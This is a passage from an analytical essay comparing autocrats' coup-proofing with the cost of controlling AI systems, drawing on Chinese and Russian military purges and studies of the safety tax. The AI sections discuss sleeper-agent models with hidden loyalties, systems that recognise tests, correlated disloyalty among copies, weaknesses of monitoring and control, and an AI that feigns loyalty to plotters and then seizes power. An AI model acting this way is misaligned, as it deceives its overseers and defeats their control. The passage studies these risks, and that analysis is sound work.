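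Rulers also appear to copy one another's coup-proofing methods. Böhmelt and colleagues point out that experimenting with these methods is dangerous. In one survey of West African leaders from 1960 to 2004, 19 percent were killed when they lost power or later, 23 percent went into exile and 29 percent were arrested. A ruler would therefore have reason to learn from others before experimenting himself.

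One study tested two ideas about whom rulers copy. It found no clear sign that non-democracies copy one another in general, but states that had experienced coups did copy others with a similar record. The study counted Suriname as a peer of Argentina only from 1980, when Suriname had its first coup attempt. The study can't easily separate learning from imitation, since a ruler might copy a neighbour's presidential guard without knowing whether it works.

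This differs from Quinlivan's view that his three regimes found their methods by trial and error. If rulers treated AI the same way, controls might spread slowly until a few governments had a serious scare, then quickly among governments that had been through something similar, whether or not the controls justified the loss in capability.

### Weak regimes and unknown motives

None of these correlations shows on its own that coup-proofing causes defeat. In a poor country with an unstable government, officers have more opportunities to seize power, so the ruler has more reason to divide them. Poverty also leaves his soldiers with worse weapons and less schooling, so the army might have lost even without coup-proofing. Researchers can adjust for national wealth and the size of the army, but it's harder to adjust for how well a government can collect taxes or get fuel to the front.

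How wars come about may also bias the statistics. Powell's doctoral research found that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting disputes with other states. If these leaders fight only when they expect an easy victory, the statistics will understate how much coup-proofing weakens their armies. If other states attack them because their armies look weak, the coup-proofed armies in the data may be unusually bad.

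Even a perfect estimate of the damage would not show what rulers intended. France's gendarmerie has military status and polices much of the countryside, and a force like that can raise a country's coup-proofing score even if nobody in the government fears a coup. Powell acknowledges that the data include forces that rulers didn't create to prevent coups, although most of these forces have some role in preventing them. Counting a government's AI systems would raise the same difficulty, because the government might keep them separate so that none becomes too powerful, or because each ministry bought its own.

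It is just as hard to tell from a count of forces whether a ruler knew that dividing his army would weaken it. One ruler may divide his army after his generals warn him that it will fight badly. Another may do it without seeing that it will do much harm, as Saddam apparently did. Their armies could get the same score, but only the first ruler has knowingly accepted a weaker army in exchange for loyalty.

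## Whom rulers promote and purge under domestic and foreign threat

We can learn more about a ruler's intentions from his promotions than from a count of his forces, because each promotion is a choice of a particular officer on a known date. If rulers weigh domestic against foreign danger, they should favour loyal officers when the threat is at home and experienced ones when it is abroad. Mattingly tested this on China's army, and his study is probably the most direct evidence on whether the threats a ruler faces affect how much competence he gives up for loyalty.

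### Career ties and combat experience in China's army

Mattingly used official biographies, newspapers and encyclopedias to trace the careers of 1,231 officers through more than 10,000 appointments. All had reached at least the level of deputy commander or deputy political commissar of a military region, or an equivalent post. (Commissars are political officers like North Vietnam's.) Most of his analysis covers 674 officers from 1978 to 2019. He looked at which of them became full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people that helps choose the country's top leaders. In recent years, current and former officers have held about a fifth of its seats.

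Loyalty is hard to observe, so Mattingly used career ties as a sign of it. He usually counted an officer as tied to a leader if the officer had served in a region while the leader held a defence post there. For example, Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, was governor of Fujian province from 1999 to 2002 and sat on committees with the region's commanders. When the province planned to halve its own workforce in 2000, Xi publicly promised those commanders that its defence forces would be spared. He must have met Wang Jiaocheng, the region's deputy chief of staff. When Xi took charge of the army, he gave Wang command of a military region and a seat on the Central Committee.

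Mattingly used education (a degree or military academy training) and combat experience since 1949 as signs of competence. The combat measure is broad because it includes officers who served in logistics and some whose biographies mention a war without saying what they did in it. Party leaders can also see how officers perform in exercises, which outsiders can't.

Over the whole period, a tie to a top leader went with a 19-point increase in an officer's chance of a Central Committee seat, from about 21 percent to about 41 percent. Education went with a 13-point increase and combat experience with a 31-point increase. So in ordinary times China's leaders seem to have wanted both loyalty and competence.

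### Three party congresses

Mattingly then compared periods, defining a domestic threat as an open split among the leaders or a mass movement for major political reform. He found two periods of such threat. The first began with the party congress of 1987. Students had protested in 150 cities the previous winter, and Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, had dismissed the party secretary for failing to control them. The second began with the congress of 2012, after Bo Xilai, a member of the party's Politburo, had campaigned openly for more power.

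Mattingly defined a foreign threat as a military confrontation that could plausibly endanger China's territory, which in practice meant one with a major power. Only one event in a database of international crises qualified, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when China tested missiles near Taiwan and the United States sent a carrier group through the strait. He therefore treated the 1997 congress as the one held under foreign threat.

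At the two congresses under domestic threat, 39 percent of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21 percent at other times. Under foreign threat, 23 percent had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6 percent otherwise. The regression results also show how much each quality improved an officer's chance of a seat, before adjusting for age and background.

| Situation | Chance of a seat without the quality | Chance of a seat with it |
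|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader, no domestic threat | 19% | 24% |
| Tie to a top leader, domestic threat | 27% | 68% |
| Combat experience, no foreign threat | 18% | 45% |
| Combat experience, foreign threat | 20% | 77% |

A tie to a top leader gave officers an advantage of about 40 points under domestic threat, but very little when things were calm at home. Another way of dividing the officers, in Mattingly's appendix, reduces the 40 points to 27. In 1997 a tie gave no clear advantage. But these were only changes of emphasis, since even in the domestic crises most generals on the Central Committee had no tie to a top leader, and in 1997 more than three-quarters had never fought in Vietnam.

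The domestic result may also have arisen because the two congresses took place under unusually powerful men. Mattingly found that ties to Deng and Xi helped officers into the Central Committee while those leaders were in office, whereas ties to Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who ruled between them, had no clear effect during their own terms. Jiang and Hu each had to share power with a predecessor. Jiang's associates did better after he had handed the party over to Hu, probably because Jiang kept control of the army for nearly two more years. A weak leader may badly want loyal generals but be unable to appoint them, so a rise in the number of loyalists could reflect a leader's power as well as his fear. Power can't be the whole explanation, though, because the congresses of 1982 and 2017 also took place under Deng and Xi and count as calm.

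### What happened when others checked the results

Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced all the main results of the 2024 version of Mattingly's study from his own data. When they replaced his threat periods with periods derived from other data, the results for domestic threat changed substantially in size and precision, and even in direction. The results for foreign threat mostly kept their direction but varied in strength.

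In *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, Mattingly (2024) questioned the quality of the alternative data. He also doubted that better data of the same kind would capture what he meant by a threat, and argued that coding threats requires knowledge of Chinese politics. He has a point, because a count of protests could miss a quarrel inside the Politburo that frightened the leadership much more. But a coder who knows the history also knows which generals rose and when, and may find it easier to see a threat in those years. Mattingly accepted that threats are difficult to measure and called the criticisms important.

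*The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion* is a re-analysis that seems to be largely AI-written and deserves some caution. It reaches almost the opposite conclusion about which half of the study is weak. It gives the published version's domestic-threat periods as 1990–93 and 2012–15, and its foreign-threat period as 2000–02. The domestic result came mainly from the years after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and the period after Bo's fall showed no clear effect on its own. The foreign result was statistically significant only for exactly 2000–02 and lost significance when the period was moved by one year. Officers who had fought Vietnam as young men in 1979 were reaching senior rank at about that time, so their rise may have had little to do with the United States.

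The same re-analysis treats the domestic result as robust. But the effect disappeared when those periods were moved two years earlier, so that the first ran from 1988 to 1991 and included the protests. Leaders may have promoted loyalists only after a crisis. The result may also depend on how the crisis is dated, which was Jetter and Swasito's objection.

The study covers hundreds of officers but only three episodes of threat, and no statistical method can make up for so few episodes. It's fairly safe to conclude that Chinese leaders have promoted officers for both ties and experience. The claim that they shift between the two as threats change is plausible, and it fits earlier research that Mattingly cites. Risa Brooks found that Egypt's army fought better once political conflict at home had declined, and Alfred Stepan found that Brazil's army became more political when it turned from external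 to internal security.

### Whether a ruler can have both

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some leaders avoid the trade-off. In Mattingly's summary, they use forms of coup-proofing that don't reduce the quality of their officers. North Vietnam's political officers, who watched commanders without taking over their decisions, look like an example. If Reiter is right, only some methods of control weaken an army, and a ruler who chooses his methods well may lose very little military strength.

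Mattingly partly agrees, since China's leaders usually promoted both loyal officers and experienced ones, but he thinks this becomes difficult in an acute crisis. One reason may be that few officers are both. In his data, about 12 percent had a tie to a top leader and about 18 percent had combat experience, so only about 2 percent would have had both if the two were unrelated. A leader who suddenly wants many more loyal generals will soon run out of loyal ones with combat experience, much as Thieu seems to have had few men like Truong.

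Mattingly also disagrees with Talmadge, who wrote in *The Dictator's Army* that China had little reason in recent years to adopt practices for preventing coups. Mattingly thinks his promotion data show that China kept using them through the 2010s. The two may disagree less than it seems. China's army has never tried to overthrow the party, but it has often decided quarrels within it, so a Chinese leader can want loyal generals without expecting a coup. Mattingly also measured only promotions, one of Talmadge's four practices, and Xi may have promoted some former colleagues because he had seen that they were good at their jobs.

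Outside China, rulers have sometimes got loyalty from officers with few other prospects. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel found that the least capable officers joined the secret police in autocratic Argentina. As Mattingly explains their argument, these men had poor prospects in the rest of the army, which tied them to the regime. Zakharov's model has the same logic, because able subordinates have better alternatives. The Argentine regime could get this result just by offering work that ambitious officers were able to turn down, even if it didn't prefer incompetence.

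Rulers can also concentrate their loyalists where they need them most. Mai Hassan found that Kenyan presidents posted officers from their own ethnic group to regions where they planned to repress opponents. This would reduce competence mainly in those regions.

### The purge of China's high command

Mattingly's data stop in 2019. Since 2023, Xi has removed most of the army's top commanders, including several he had promoted. He dismissed his defence minister, Li Shangfu, in October 2023, and the party expelled He Weidong, one of the army's two most senior generals, in October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, estimated in February 2026 that China had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022 (Li 2026, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*).

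The purge went further in 2026. In January, China opened investigations into Zhang Youxia, who ranked second only to Xi in the military command, and Liu Zhenli, another member of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In June, six generals lost their seats in the legislature (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026), which also ended their legal protection from arrest. On 28 August, the legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state commission, leaving Xi and one other active member of what had been a body of seven (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026).

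The party promoted General Zhang Shengmin, who helps run the army's internal discipline, to the Politburo on 29 October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) describes him as a former political commissar who has led the purges. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) counts 33 people expelled from the party on the same day, though some may have been civilians.

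This is an odd way to treat generals by Mattingly's measures. Zhang Youxia had fought in Vietnam in 1979 and Liu in the border clashes of the 1980s, so they were among the few serving generals with any combat experience. Ties to Xi did not protect officers either. Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi for many years, lost his seat in the legislature on the same day in August. A career tie may get an officer promoted, but it evidently wasn't enough for Xi to trust him. If the same is true of AI, which is an inference, a ruler might accept a much less capable system for the sake of control and still not feel in control of it.

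### Loyalty or corruption

Analysts' disagreement about the purpose of the purges is partly about the purpose of China's army. RAND researcher Timothy Heath argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025) that the army exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. Asia Times' *Questioning China's ability to fight* (2025) lists the weaknesses Heath sees, including promotion for loyalty, time spent on ideology instead of realistic training, and centralised decisions that make it hard to adapt in battle.

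*The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) argues the opposite, based on the Chinese army's own publications and activities. On this account, the army concentrates on preparing for war and doesn't regard crushing unrest as its main job, although it doesn't yet have the capabilities it was supposed to have by 2027.

The party presents the purges as a campaign against corruption and indiscipline. In October, the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (Xinhua, 2026) credited Xi's leadership with removing serious hidden dangers from the party, the state and the military. In *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026), Mingda Qiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Xi sees corruption and breaches of discipline as "existential challenges" for the party.

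Corruption in the army was real, and it did military harm. Mattingly's later study of more than 12,000 appointments, *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, found that ties to the generals on the Central Military Commission strongly predicted promotion under Hu Jintao. Corruption trials later showed that officers had systematically paid their patrons for promotions. Under Xi, ties to those generals stopped helping and ties to Xi began to matter. Mattingly concluded that Xi had probably made the army more loyal and, on balance, more professional. If so, loyalty and professionalism rose together for a while, as Reiter's argument allows. But Mattingly wrote this before most of the recent purges.

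Official charges tend to combine the two explanations, so they don't settle the question. When China announced the removal of two top generals on 21 September, it accused them of both disloyalty and corruption, according to *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'* (Ruberry 2026). A party leader may not even see these as separate offences, since a general who sells promotions is building a following of his own.

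The immediate harm to China's military is easier to see than the motive for the purges. Shaw, Erickson and Sharman (2026), in *Flying Higher and Higher*, note that China's navy commissioned its third aircraft carrier while its commander was missing from view. By August 2026, newly promoted generals had taken over some key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Honest replacements may eventually command better than the men they replaced, but until then the army has inexperienced leaders and probably officers who are nervous about making decisions.

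Whatever his reasons, Xi accepted this disruption during an intense rivalry with the United States, which is also China's main rival in AI. This fits Talmadge's argument that even a pressing foreign threat may override fears about internal enemies only slowly and partially. But Xi may not feel very threatened from abroad. Heath (2025), in *China's National Security*, argues that Chinese leaders see Taiwan mainly as a political problem. If they don't expect a war soon, the purges fit Mattingly's theory quite well, and we can infer little from them about what Xi would do if he thought he was about to lose a war.

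Russia's war in Ukraine gives some idea of how a ruler treats his commanders once fighting has started. In October 2022, after a series of defeats, Vladimir Putin gave overall command to Sergei Surovikin, a general known for ruthless competence. Three months later he put Surovikin under Valery Gerasimov, the long-serving chief of the general staff, who shared responsibility for the failed invasion. Surovikin vanished from public view after the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in June 2023, and soon lost his command of the aerospace forces. The mutiny can explain his disappearance, but not his demotion five months earlier. In July 2023 the army dismissed Ivan Popov, a general who had complained about heavy losses and a lack of equipment for locating enemy artillery, and a court later jailed him for fraud. Yet in 2024 Putin also replaced his old ally Sergei Shoigu as defence minister with an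 economist, Andrei Belousov, apparently to get more out of military spending. Putin's choice of Surovikin looks similar to Saddam's promotion of competent officers in his guard once Iran was winning. His treatment of Popov is closer to what Egorov and Sonin's theory of degenerate autocracy would predict.

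## How AI systems differ from soldiers as a danger to a ruler

Xi and Putin turned on generals they had known for years. No ruler has that kind of history with an AI system, and AI differs from an officer corps in other ways that could undermine the comparison. Some differences suggest that rulers will worry too little about AI to give up any capability for control. Others suggest that AI is harder to control than any officer, in which case a well-informed ruler should be more careful with it than rulers have been with their armies.

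### What rulers have learned to fear

Many coups have taught autocrats to fear their officers, but no AI system has overthrown a government. If rulers learn mainly from their own disasters or those of similar rulers, as the spread of coup-proofing methods suggests, they may do little about AI until it badly frightens one of them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators should worry about AI now. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he argues that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from subordinates, who might overthrow a ruler or turn him into a puppet. An autocrat who gave AI too much power could also become its puppet. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship, Harari says, it would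 have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

Paranoia wouldn't necessarily protect the ruler, because the AI wouldn't need to command troops. A system that sorted his intelligence reports could get rid of a loyal general by making him look like a plotter. Stalin purged his officers without credible evidence of a plot, so a frightened ruler doesn't need much persuading. But many coup-proofed rulers have several security agencies that watch one another, a defence that Harari doesn't discuss. Under Saddam, this made it harder for any one agency to control what he believed. It would also make manipulation by an AI harder, unless all the agencies got their analysis from the same system.

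Harari argues that dictators are vulnerable to AI, but he gives no example of one who has held back from using it for this reason. In the same interview, he describes surveillance uses that might well lead a dictator to buy more AI. Romania's communist secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still couldn't keep track of everyone all the time, whereas a modern successor could use phones, cameras and software.

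Rulers' fear of officers might still carry over to AI, since they have extended it to new forces before. Saddam built up the Republican Guard to protect himself from the army, then added another force to protect himself from the Guard. He seems to have distrusted anyone who could remove him, and an AI system that ran his air defences could do that too. This is only a guess about how rulers would think.

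### Judging an officer and judging a model

A ruler can usually guess what a general wants because he knows the man's family, his rivals and the job he was hoping for, and he can bribe or threaten him. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a book review in Philosophy Now, points out that "you can't send an AI to the gulag". An AI system's aims, if that is the right word, come from a training process that its makers only partly understand, and they have to infer those aims largely from its behaviour.

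Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI system has no hidden purpose, because a system with one would also behave well while people were checking it. Forethought points to AI "sleeper agents", built by researchers as demonstrations, that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 it thought such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that anyone adding a secret loyalty to a prominent system would struggle to hide it from colleagues. It expected this to change as AI took over the work of building AI, because a company's head could then get that work done without involving anyone else.

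Officers hide their intentions too, and they are much harder to test. Hafez al-Asad had known his brother Rifaat all his life and still put him in charge of the largest force in Damascus. Engineers can, in effect, invite an AI system to join a thousand fake conspiracies, wiping its memory each time, but a ruler can't do that with a general. If the system stays loyal in 1,000 independent trials, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that it would betray the ruler in fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 situations of that kind.

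But this figure is a poor guide if the system can recognise a test, or if it misbehaves only after a signal that the testers don't know about. More capable systems are probably better at recognising tests, which would make them more dangerous for much the same reason as Egorov and Sonin's able vizier, who is better at judging when betrayal would benefit him.

### Copies that fail together

Human plotters have to recruit people one at a time, and anyone they approach may report them. Copies of one AI model might not have to recruit anyone, because whatever leads one copy to disobey could make them all disobey.

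Suppose a coup needs at least five of a ruler's ten commanders, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of joining. The chance that five or more join is about 0.16 percent. If the ruler replaces the commanders with ten copies of a model that has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, either all ten copies are disloyal or none is. The chance of losing at least five is then 10 percent, about 60 times higher. But the copies would be safer if a single traitor could kill the ruler, because the chance that at least one is disloyal is still 10 percent, compared with 65 percent for the commanders.

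The numbers are invented and exaggerate the contrast, since real officers often join a coup because they expect others to. But copies also pose a practical danger. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when nobody else intervened, and that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. Disloyal systems could also pass a hidden loyalty on to successors they helped build.

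*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes a related problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on shared models lose the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss. The paper is about military judgement, not treachery, but a staff that consulted a single model would probably be slow to notice either a bad plan or a disloyal system.

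### Which coup-proofing measures have an equivalent

A ruler who did see AI as a threat could take many of his methods from coup-proofing. The parallels below are inferences, although Forethought recommends versions of the first two.

| What rulers do with officers | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build rival forces | Buy systems from several suppliers and have them check one another | There are few leading suppliers, and their systems may share flaws |
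| Divide command | Limit the weapons that any one system or person can direct | The systems may coordinate less well in battle |
| Restrict information | Cut systems off from networks and from one another | A system that sees less is less useful |
| Spy on officers | Record what each system does and have people or other systems check it | The records may be too long or obscure for people to follow |
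| Move commanders often | Wipe memories and replace models | A new model may inherit the old one's hidden loyalty |
| Appoint relatives and members of the ruler's own sect | Have trusted engineers build the system | The engineers' loyalty doesn't guarantee the system's |
| Pay officers well and punish traitors | Nothing reliable | A finished system may have nothing it wants to keep |

Training rewards and penalises a model, but this shapes its behaviour in advance, whereas a salary or a threat gives an officer a continuing reason to stay loyal. The lack of an equivalent for AI matters because paying officers well protects a ruler without weakening the army. Divided command and restricted information do have fairly close equivalents, but they seriously damaged South Vietnam's army. So a ruler may have to rely on methods that make AI less capable, unless close monitoring turns out to have little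 effect on its performance, as in North Vietnam's army.

Some precautions, such as keeping potential conspirators apart, are easier with AI. A general whose ruler keeps him away from other generals will resent it and may find a way to contact them anyway. An AI system without a network connection may have no way to reach other systems, and the ruler doesn't have to worry about offending it.

Forethought also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The recommendation is meant for democracies, and it would restrain the head of state as well as his generals. An autocrat would presumably apply it to everyone except himself. But if one man can command every system, anyone who steals his credentials or imitates him convincingly might take over the whole force at once. A human army gives him some protection against this, because at least a few officers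 would probably check with the palace.

### AI as a cure for disloyal men

A ruler may see AI mainly as a way to stop depending on people he already fears, though the argument so far has treated it as another threat to him. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, draws on an article he wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier to describe two ways AI could free autocrats from the trade-off between loyalty and competence. They could use it to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that one advantage is that the police won't search their homes. Artificial presenters also won't interrupt the news to protest against the war, as a Russian television journalist did in 2022.

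Forethought describes a much more extensive replacement of people, in which autonomous weapons that obeyed one person wouldn't refuse an illegal or cruel order. After taking power, a ruler could even replace the people who had helped him. In *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, Truex quotes a similar warning about how repressive AI-enabled autocracies could become.

A ruler could benefit without automating his whole army. A parallel military only has to stop disloyal troops near key sites, so a fairly small force of machines around the palace might be enough. Using machines would also remove the shortage of trusted men that limited the Asads. However, Forethought's scenario, written in 2025, depends on AI and robots much more capable than those that existed then.

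Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, is more sceptical. AI can help a regime see what people are doing, but the regime's henchmen still have to make the arrests, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. Even if Bashar al-Asad knew in 2024 that his commanders wouldn't fight, this would have helped him only if he had somebody else to send.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects surveillance to deal with some of this resistance, because it will let autocrats find the officials who leak, refuse to cooperate or deliberately work slowly. She and Lian could both be right, because surveillance should work well against a few disobedient officials in an otherwise obedient ministry, but badly when most of the people who would have to punish them are disobedient too.

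Officials may also stop the surveillance. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Even without such resistance, surveillance makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a tradeoff in how every such system sets its threshold for calling someone a risk. With a low threshold, the regime harasses innocent people and provokes a backlash, while with a high one it misses real threats. Suppose 20 of 10,000 officers are plotting, and the software flags 90 percent of the plotters but also 2 percent of the loyal officers. It will flag 18 plotters and about 200 loyal officers. A stricter setting might flag only 10 loyal officers, but also only 10 plotters. Either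 list is useful to a ruler who can investigate quietly, but one who arrests everyone on the longer list may create more plotters than he catches.

Lian's objection weakens as machines take over more of the physical work of coercion. While the objection holds, a ruler may try to automate that work too, so his distrust of people would lead him to use more AI.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks something like this is happening in China. In his view, Xi's purges reflect distrust of human commanders, and the army's turn to AI reflects a hope that machines can make up for losing them. This would resemble how some coup-proofed regimes used weapons of mass destruction to make up for weak armies. But Xi could have bought the AI because his rivals have it and purged the generals because he thought they were corrupt, and outsiders would see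 the same two policies either way.

A ruler could even see AI as dangerous and still want more of it. Take the earlier example of a ruler under severe threat, with a 35 percent chance of falling to his own side and a 30 percent chance of falling to outsiders, who survives about 46 percent of the time. Suppose that replacing officers with AI cuts those risks to 10 and 20 percent but adds a new risk, a, that the AI itself removes him. His chance of survival is then

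0.90 × 0.80 × (1 − a)

which is better than 46 percent as long as a is below about 37 percent. He could believe there was a one-in-three chance that AI would turn on him and still, on these invented numbers, be right to prefer it to his generals.

### Dependence on engineers

A ruler who automates his subordinates' work still depends on the people who build and maintain the machines. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes betrayed them. These specialists decide which warnings reach the ruler, and their work is too technical for him to check. Gunitsky imagines a future mutiny like Wagner's 2023 march towards Moscow, but with engineers who have made a deal with the rebels and let the alerts arrive a few hours late.

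There is some evidence that Russia's government values such people. When IT workers began leaving the country in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages instead of threatening them. This shows that they were hard to replace, but not that the government feared them, since a government would do much the same for any scarce workers its economy needed.

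A few dozen engineers might be easier to watch and pay than thousands of officers, and they have no troops. If AI could maintain itself, the ruler might not need them at all, but then nobody could tell him whether the system was still obeying him.

Most autocracies can't build leading systems and will have to rent them. Gunitsky compares this with the old practice of hiring foreign guards, which is itself a form of coup-proofing. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor's company half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. Foreign guards have few local allies, so it is hard for them to take power themselves, and the same is probably true of a foreign AI company. But the company's government may cut off the service. In June 2026, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and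 the company shut them off for everyone until Washington lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler who feared this more than a coup might choose a weaker system that he could run himself. He would be giving up capability for control over his supply of AI, rather than over the AI itself.

### Obedience without safety

Even a ruler who wants firm control of AI may care only whether it obeys him. Thieu, who knowingly kept incompetent commanders for political reasons, might have accepted an AI system that made up intelligence reports or mistook an airliner for a bomber, as long as it never took orders from anyone else.

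In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and its head of state insists that they obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders but don't specify which takes priority, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. To him they are working properly, though a safety researcher would say they lack an important safeguard.

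It also matters which person a controllable system obeys. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the Chinese army's official newspaper. The number of articles insisting that human commanders keep the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, slightly faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. The articles mostly justify this on professional grounds, that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim notes that these counts show the army's official position, not what officers privately believe.

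The rule would give officers more control over AI. If Xi doesn't trust his commanders, a system that waits for their approval may not reassure him. He might prefer one that answers directly to him and lets him overrule them. Officers, however, have an interest in a rule that keeps them in charge.

Obedience and safety overlap, however. Forethought warns that plotters might unwittingly use an AI system that only pretends to share their aims. Their coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself. They would be much less likely to use an obviously unreliable system, so the danger comes from one that appears loyal. To rule this out, a ruler's engineers would have to learn what the system does when it thinks nobody is checking, which is also one of the main problems in AI safety research. A very suspicious ruler might therefore pay for a good deal of safety work for selfish reasons, though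 he would have much less reason to pay for tests of whether his air defences can recognise an airliner.

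## Measured costs of keeping AI systems under control

How much capability a suspicious ruler would have to give up for control depends on the method and on how sure he wants to be that it works. Most published measurements cover how much capability a model loses when it is trained to refuse harmful requests. Such training is closer to content control than to making a system loyal to one man or easy to stop.

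### Training models to refuse

The early findings mostly concern training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones rated highly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of the tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

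The same training could also make a model more useful, so the tax can be negative. A raw language model only continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions until this training teaches it to answer. Discipline helps armies in a similar way, since soldiers who follow orders usually fight better. Rulers lose military strength when they demand control beyond ordinary discipline, and AI may lose capability in the same way.

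Newer studies look at reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and the other with long reasoning about why the request was harmful. They tested the model on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

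| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful questions it answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but it erased more than the model had gained from learning to reason. Training on the long refusals lowered its score by 7 points, and it still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Each kind of training took about 15 minutes or less on eight chips, so in Leike's terms the development tax was tiny and the performance tax was enormous. The test also counted mild requests as harmful, such as one for a Spanish swear word, which Huang and colleagues use as an example.

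Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable, at least when a developer teaches reasoning first and safety afterwards. But the size of the loss varied a lot between models. Training on long refusals lowered s1.1-32B's score on the science test by 7 points, but lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its answers) by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suspect the second model lost less because the refusals came from a closely related model and so resembled its own writing.

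Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training a model to imitate a fixed answer changes how it writes throughout, though whether it refuses depends mostly on its first few words. An answer that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help. In their method, the model writes its own answer while a frozen copy, instructed to be careful, shows what it would have written at each word. The two differ mainly near the start, so the training changes little else.

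They compared this with training on long refusals from another model, testing five small models on mathematics, science and coding. The table gives average reasoning scores.

| Model | Before safety training | After imitating another model's answers | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 66.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
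| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.8 |

Imitation lowered the models' scores by 4.5 points on average, while the new method lowered them by 0.4 and made all five models safer. Qwen3-8B's overall score rose under the new method, but only because it did better on the two coding tests; it did slightly worse at mathematics and science. The gain probably had little to do with safety, because imitation raised one of those coding scores by almost as much while making the model less safe overall. The smallest model lost the most points under both methods, but larger models didn't consistently lose fewer.

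Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to remove the tax mathematically. Training changes a model in many small steps. They work out which change would most improve safety (s) and which would most improve reasoning (r), and if the two conflict, they replace s with

s − [(s · r) / |r|²] r

The method removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, suppose the direction that improves reasoning, r, is (1, 0) and the safety change, s, is (−3, 4). The −3 would damage reasoning, so the method drops it and applies (0, 4), which is 80 percent as large as the original change. The protection is approximate because it is exact only for extremely small steps.

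With this method, the average capability scores of three smaller models changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 1,024 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73. DeepSeek-R1 is the largest model in any of these studies, but a knowledge test may not detect a loss of ability in mathematics or programming.

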